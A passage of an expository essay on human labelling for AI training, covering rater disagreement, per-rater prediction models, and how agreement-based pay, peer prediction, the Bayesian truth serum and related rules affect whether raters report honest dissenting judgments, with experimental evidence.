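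In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data to see how much of the disagreement came from the items and how much from the raters. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times higher on ambiguous items than on clear ones, which raised a typical rater's chance of departing from it from about 6% to 35%. Differences between raters mattered far less. On a clear item, a rater one standard deviation more prone to depart from the consensus would do so about 7.5% of the time instead of 6%. Four raters are too few to measure such differences well, but removing any of them would have done little to reduce the disagreement.

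Raters departed from the consensus more often on ambiguous items, but they took back their own labels slightly less often on those items. If departures were mostly mistakes, one would expect raters to take back their labels more often on ambiguous items. The finding may partly result from the method, because the researchers used the raters' own labels to decide which items were ambiguous.

Chew and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether a task has one shared answer. The developer has raters judge each other's labels, then checks whose labels each rater approves. If everyone struggles with the same items, and approval depends little on whose label it is, raters are probably looking for the same answer and finding some items hard. If certain pairs of raters regularly approve each other's labels and reject other people's, they probably hold distinct views. In that case, a low agreement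 score is a poor reason to remove someone. But the test cannot rule out that raters who approve each other's labels share a careless habit or a deliberate slant.

### Predicting each rater's labels

A developer can also keep all the raters and train a model to predict how each would label an item. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built such a model from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained the main part of the network on all the raters' labels, so that it learns what the texts have in common, and gave each rater a separate final layer that learns how she responds. The model's single verdict is the majority vote among the labels it predicts for the raters.

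Predicting how every rater would label a phrase, then taking the majority of those predictions, reduces the inconsistency between majority labels from different panels of raters. If the predictions were right, the majority label would be the same each time the phrase appeared.

The researchers tried this on 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The model predicted the majority label with an F1 score of 59.5, against 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels alone. The gain is small, but training took only 22 minutes instead of 21. Training a separate model for each rater took 158 minutes and scored only 53.5, because some raters had labelled too few posts.

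The spread of predicted labels can also indicate how contested an item is. It matched the spread of real labels better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. A developer could use it to send contested items to more raters, including people from groups the content affects, before deciding that anyone had made a mistake.

The method worked less well on emotions, which 82 people had labelled in Reddit comments. It beat the ordinary model on joy and sadness but did worse on anger, disgust, fear and surprise, and most of the differences were small. Some people had labelled fewer than 100 comments. Raters marked fear in about 1.6% of comments on average, so someone who labelled 100 comments would have given the model one or two examples of what she found fearful.

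When the researchers kept only the 53 people who had each given more than 1,000 labels, the method did better than the ordinary model on four of the six emotions. But this excluded 29 people who may have worked just as carefully. A method meant to preserve minority views can therefore lose them too, if the people who hold them do little work or leave early.

The model also does not separate honest dissent from bad work. A rater who always clicks "safe" gets his own final layer, which quickly learns to predict "safe", and his predicted vote then counts on every item, not just those he labelled. Someone who slants her labels about landlords gains influence in the same way. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that a developer could apply MACE to the predicted labels to account for each rater's trustworthiness, but this would bring back MACE's difficulty with honest dissenters.

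## Do rewards for agreement change what honest raters report?

If a rater's pay or future work depends on agreeing with others, she may learn to submit the label she expects most of them to choose instead of the one she believes is right. A developer could then lose dissenting judgments even without removing any dissenters, because filters can only work with the labels that raters submit.

### Ten cents for a match

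Suppose a rater thinks an assistant's reply is harmful but expects 70% of other raters to label it not harmful. She earns ten cents if her label matches that of another rater picked at random. By her estimate, an honest label has a 30% chance of matching and would earn her three cents on average, while "not harmful" would earn her seven.

The same problem arises with any opinion she expects fewer than half of her colleagues to share. Raising the payment makes it worse, because at a dollar per match, reporting honestly would cost her 40 cents instead of four.

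A cutoff on agreement can penalise honesty even more. Suppose a firm compares 50 of a rater's labels each week with other people's, and gives her more work only if at least 38 match. On 35 items she holds the common view and has an 85% chance of a match. On the other 15 she expects only 30% of her colleagues to agree with her. If she reports her own view on all 50 items, she passes in about 12% of weeks. If she reports the majority view on those 15 instead, she passes in about 84%.

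Each rater who conforms also gives the remaining dissenters more reason to conform. Suppose 30% of raters think a reply is harmful, and half of them start reporting that it isn't. Only 15% of labels are then "harmful", so the remaining dissenters earn an average of 1.5 cents by answering honestly and 8.5 cents by conforming. The chance that two random raters agree rises from 58% to about 75%, which looks like an improvement in quality. If the raters were comparing two answers and the split moved from 70–30 to 85–15, the best-fitting gap in the Bradley-Terry model would double, from about 0.85 to 1.73, and the reward model would learn a much stronger preference than the raters have.

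Raters may also be wrong about what their colleagues think. Suppose 60% of them privately think a reply is harmful, but each expects most of the others to call it not harmful. If they all give the label they expect from the others, they will agree unanimously on "not harmful", even though most of them think that label is wrong.

The usual checks would miss a rater who conforms, because she agrees with her colleagues, passes gold items with clear answers, and can make the same guess when she sees an item again. Liu and colleagues' theory of bonuses does not apply to her either, because it covers only carelessness.

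### Learning the rules and hiding a judgment

Developers want raters to change some of their labels. Suppose that, under the guidelines, a reply about medicine is harmful only if it recommends more than the dose on the packet. A new rater marks a reply that recommends the packet dose as harmful, learns the rule from a reviewer, and marks the next such reply as not harmful. The new label is honest because her considered judgment under the instructions has changed.

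Suppose the guidelines ask raters to use their own judgment about jokes. A rater thinks that jokes about disability are harmful but loses a few cents whenever she says so, so she starts marking them as not harmful, although she hasn't changed her mind. She is misreporting, even though she means no harm and only the developer's payment rule led her to do it.

Agreement rises in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from a rising score which is happening. The developer could ask a sample of raters, with no pay at stake, what they think of items they labelled earlier. The rater who learned the rule about doses would give the same label again, while the rater who hides her view of the jokes might not. Reviewers could also cite a guideline for every correction, and when scoring raters, the developer could ignore disagreements that no guideline settles.

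### Peer prediction

Economists have designed payment rules that let a rater earn more by being honest even when she expects most other raters to disagree with her. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) deals with reviews of products and sellers. If an eBay seller has an excellent record, a buyer who has a bad experience will still expect the next buyer to be satisfied. Paying her for matching the next review would lead her to hide her bad experience.

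Under peer prediction, a rater's pay depends on how well her label predicts another rater's label for the same item. The operator first estimates from past data how often raters give each label and how often two raters agree on an item. When a rater submits a label, the operator combines it with these estimates to forecast the second rater's label, and pays the first rater according to the forecast's accuracy.

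The payment follows a proper scoring rule. Like Hao and Duan's squared-error rule, it rewards a forecaster most, on average, for stating what she believes. Miller and colleagues discuss three such rules. Under the quadratic rule, if the forecast gave probability g to the label that the second rater chose,

score = 2 × g − (the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities)

Return to the rater who thinks the reply is harmful. Suppose past data show that when one rater calls a reply harmful, 30% of others do too, and when one rater calls it not harmful, only 10% of others call it harmful. With payments of ten cents per point, she faces these choices:

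| Her label | Pay if the second rater says "harmful" | Pay if he says "not harmful" | Her expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.2 cents | 8.2 cents | 5.8 cents |
| Not harmful | −6.2 cents | 9.8 cents | 5.0 cents |

The label "not harmful" produces a confident forecast, which earns slightly more if the second rater agrees but costs 6.2 cents if he doesn't. The first rater sees a 30% chance that he won't, so she expects to earn more by answering honestly, even though she still expects to be outvoted. The operator can add a fixed amount to every payment so that no rater owes money.

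The advantage of honesty is only 0.8 cents here, and it shrinks with the square of the difference between the two forecasts. If they differed by two percentage points instead of 20, the advantage would be 0.008 cents. Miller and colleagues point out that an operator can increase the payments until they outweigh the effort of honest work or a rater's outside interest in the result. In principle, this could deter even a rater who slants her labels on purpose. But if a rater's opinion on a close call barely helps predict anyone else's, the payments might have to be enormous.

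Peer prediction also requires the rater and the operator to have the same beliefs about other raters. Suppose the reply contains a joke about disability and the rater is disabled. She knows from experience that such jokes do harm, but she expects only 10% of her colleagues to call the reply harmful, while the operator still forecasts 30%. She now earns an average of 7.4 cents for honestly answering "harmful" and 8.2 cents for answering "not harmful". With these payments, she earns more by hiding her view whenever she expects fewer than 20% of her colleagues to share it.

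Miller and colleagues recognise that systematic differences in taste are a problem. They suggest that the operator use past ratings to estimate different types of rater, and let raters report their own expectations, preferably before they see the item. Both remedies require much more information than a single label. If past raters hid their views, the operator's estimates would be wrong from the start.

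A related difficulty comes from Prendergast's model of "yes men", in which an employee has her own opinion and a separate idea of what her boss will think. If her pay depends on the boss's opinion, no scoring rule can extract her own opinion alone. A rater who knows her reviewer's tastes is in the same position. Miller and colleagues propose asking for each judgement separately. For example, an economist on a mixed panel might say how good a proposal looks to economists and how good it looks to computer scientists.

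Finally, peer prediction makes honesty a Nash equilibrium, so no rater can gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Other equilibria can also exist. In the example above, about one honest label in eight would be "harmful", and honest raters would average 7.9 cents per reply. If everyone always said "not harmful" without reading the replies, each would earn 9.8 cents per reply. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that the honest equilibrium is typically not the one that pays best.

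### The Bayesian truth serum

Another method avoids the need for past data by asking each rater two questions. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) has people give their own answer and also predict how many others will give each answer. A high score goes to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, even if they are not the most common. The score for an answer is

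ln(actual share who gave it / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric one. A second score rewards accurate predictions, so that people have a reason to take the second question seriously.

The rater in the example predicts that 30% of her colleagues will call the reply harmful. Suppose those who think it is not harmful predict 10%. If 30% do call it harmful, as she expects, the average prediction is about 14%, and she scores ln(0.30/0.14), or about 0.77, for saying "harmful". She would score about −0.18 for saying "not harmful", because 70% give that answer and the average prediction for it is 83%.

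The method works because people treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Those who find the reply harmful predict more "harmful" labels than other people do, so they expect that label to be more common than the average prediction. According to Prelec, this removes all bias in favour of consensus, even for people who believe they are in a minority.

The argument assumes that all raters start with the same beliefs about the population, and that their predictions differ only because each has learned her own opinion. This may not hold for a group whose views are predictably different. Suppose everybody knows that one rater in ten finds a joke harmful. The actual and predicted shares are then both 10%, so both answers score zero and honesty brings no advantage. If a public controversy leads most raters to predict 20%, "harmful" scores −0.69 and "not harmful" scores 0.12.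 A rater who finds the joke harmful, and knows that her colleagues overestimate how many others do, would score better by hiding her view.

The truth serum's guarantee also holds only as the number of raters per item grows without limit, as Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) explain in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. A later version works for small groups, but raters can earn the maximum by all giving the same answer every time. A developer who collects one label per comparison could not use any of these methods, since each needs at least one other rater's answer.

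### Subtracting agreement on unrelated items

Dasgupta and Ghosh designed a rule of their own for crowd workers, who form an opinion only because someone pays them to look. It asks for nothing except labels:

reward = (agreement on the shared item) − (agreement expected from the two raters' labels on other items)

In the simplest version, a rater gains ten cents if her label matches another rater's label on the same reply, and loses ten cents if it matches another rater's label on an unrelated reply. Suppose raters call one reply in eight harmful. If the rater in the example says "harmful", she has a 30% chance of the gain and a 12.5% chance of the loss, so she earns 1.75 cents on average. If she says "not harmful", the chances are 70% and 87.5%, so she loses 1.75 cents on average.

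Someone who always says "not harmful" gains and loses equally often, so they earn nothing overall. This removes the main weakness of peer prediction. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more. If a trusted rater has even a small chance of also labelling each item, such work is essentially the only equilibrium. The rule needs only a few labels per item, and raters don't have to predict anything.

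The proof assumes that every item has a true answer and that raters who make an effort find it at least half the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest screening raters in advance to ensure this level of accuracy. They say that peer prediction and the truth serum address a different situation, in which there may be no true answer and an honest person may well be in the minority.

Under this rule, the dissenter who called 30 of the majority's 80 "safe" replies unsafe would earn less by reporting honestly than by hiding her dissent. The rule subtracts the agreement expected by chance, as Cohen's kappa does. If all her colleagues give the majority's label, she agrees with them on 70% of the replies, against 50% expected by chance, and earns two cents per reply. If she hid her 30 dissenting judgments, she would agree on 100%, against 68% expected, and earn 3.2 cents per reply, or 60% more. The rule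 protects a rater who is sometimes outvoted on items where her view is still more common than usual, but not one who applies a standard that nobody else shares. A rater who mostly disagreed with her colleagues would have negative expected pay.

Liu and colleagues doubt that contracts of this kind suit comparisons of AI answers at all, because these typically have no true label.

### What people did when paid by these rules

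The theorems describe people who understand their incentives and expect others to be honest. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested what people do in practice by having 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers play 861 games based on a Halloween story. Each player secretly received a sweet from a house without knowing which of two types it was. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one type of house and 70% at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player then told a clown which sweet they had received, and could lie. They were paid according to their own claim and those of the other players. Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of earlier claims, but could not talk to each other.

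The payments came from a family of rules that includes the original peer-prediction method as a special case. In the first version, a player earned $1.50 when they and another player both reported M&M's, $1.20 when both reported gummy bears, and 10 or 30 cents when their reports differed. Honest reporting was an equilibrium worth 91 cents a round. By the end, all players in about 46% of games were reporting M&M's whatever they had received, while players had settled on honest reporting in only about 5% of games. Players averaged $1.13 a round, more than they would have earned in the honest equilibrium.

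Gao and colleagues then tried to make it harder for players to settle on identical claims. When a match on either sweet paid the same, 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common. In a third version, with four players, any one of them could gain by switching away from an identical claim. In a fourth, identical claims paid only 15 cents, while honesty paid an average of 50 cents. The last two versions largely stopped players from making identical claims, but no game settled on honesty. Many players seemed to choose at random or keep changing their approach.

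In a final version of the experiment, each player played alone and was paid a flat 90 cents a round. Two-thirds of these players were honest in every round, compared with 15% to 20% under three of the four peer-prediction rules. Gao and colleagues conclude that such rules may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than playing strategically.

This is good evidence that payments for agreement can stop people from reporting information they would otherwise report honestly. It is less direct evidence about raters who expect to be outvoted, because whichever sweet a player received, another player was more likely than not to have received the same kind (59% for M&M's and 66% for gummy bears). Players learned to coordinate on one answer, rather than to hide a view they knew was unpopular. The researchers had also told players that false claims were acceptable, and players had no convictions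 about which sweet to report. A rater who thinks a reply is dangerous may be more reluctant to call it safe.

Coordination was easier in the game than it would be in a labelling project, because players met the same partners in every round and saw what those partners had claimed. The flat-pay players saw nobody else's claims, so they may have been honest partly because they played alone. Players also only had to look at a sweet to report honestly, whereas judging two long answers takes work, and flat pay gives a rater no financial reason to do it. Gao and colleagues accept that peer prediction may do better when honest work is much harder than strategic play.

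Results from other settings are more favourable. Gao and colleagues cite a 2012 study by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, which asked psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. More admitted to doing so under the Bayesian truth serum than in a control group. The respondents were not playing repeatedly with the same partners, so they had little opportunity to coordinate. They may have responded to the idea that honesty would be rewarded, since few people could check the formula themselves.

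Gao and colleagues also mention a 2011 experiment in which Shaw, Horton and Chen tested several incentives, including a description of the truth serum, on online workers doing content analysis. Workers were more accurate when they had to think about their peers' answers and had money at stake. This helps if the task has a right answer that careful people tend to find. But the improvement is little evidence about the effect on honest dissent, because a worker who gives up a sincere minority view for the majority's correct one also becomes more accurate.

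Even a simple reward for agreement can work well on the right task. In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, Waggoner and Chen cite the great success of the ESP Game, in which two strangers see the same picture and score points when they type the same word. If the picture shows a dog, both can score by typing "dog". But a player has no reason to name a rare breed that only she recognises. An expert rater who notices that a letter to a landlord cites an invented law is in a similar position if she doubts that her colleagues will look it up.

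### Conformity among people who judge AI answers

None of these experiments used people who compare AI answers for a living, so they cannot show how often such raters conform. Munir and colleagues give a credible account of insecure workers guessing what the client wants, but they do not show what share of labels this affects. The Mechanical Turk workers surveyed by Huang and colleagues described adjusting their effort, not their answers, to the client.

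The size of the incentive also varies between projects. A rater has little to gain by conforming if she is paid a flat hourly rate and her agreement score has no consequences. When only one person labels each comparison, she has no colleague to match and would have to guess what a reviewer or an answer key will say. She also gains little if she can't predict her colleagues' answers with much confidence. In the ten-cent example, if she expects 55% of them to disagree with her, conforming earns her only one cent more than honesty. The temptation is greatest when a rater knows her view is unusual, as an experienced tenant may know that most people prefer courteous letters.

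A labelling firm could measure the effect by telling a random half of its raters that agreement will affect their future work, and telling the other half that it will not. Both halves would get the same guidelines and hourly pay. The guidelines would give an answer for some items and leave others to the raters' judgment. If agreement rose only on items with an answer in the guidelines, raters would probably be learning the rules. If it also rose on the judgment items, they might be hiding their views or simply reading more carefully. Asking anonymously about the same items afterwards would help to distinguish hidden views from careful reading, because raters could then give their real views without risking future work.
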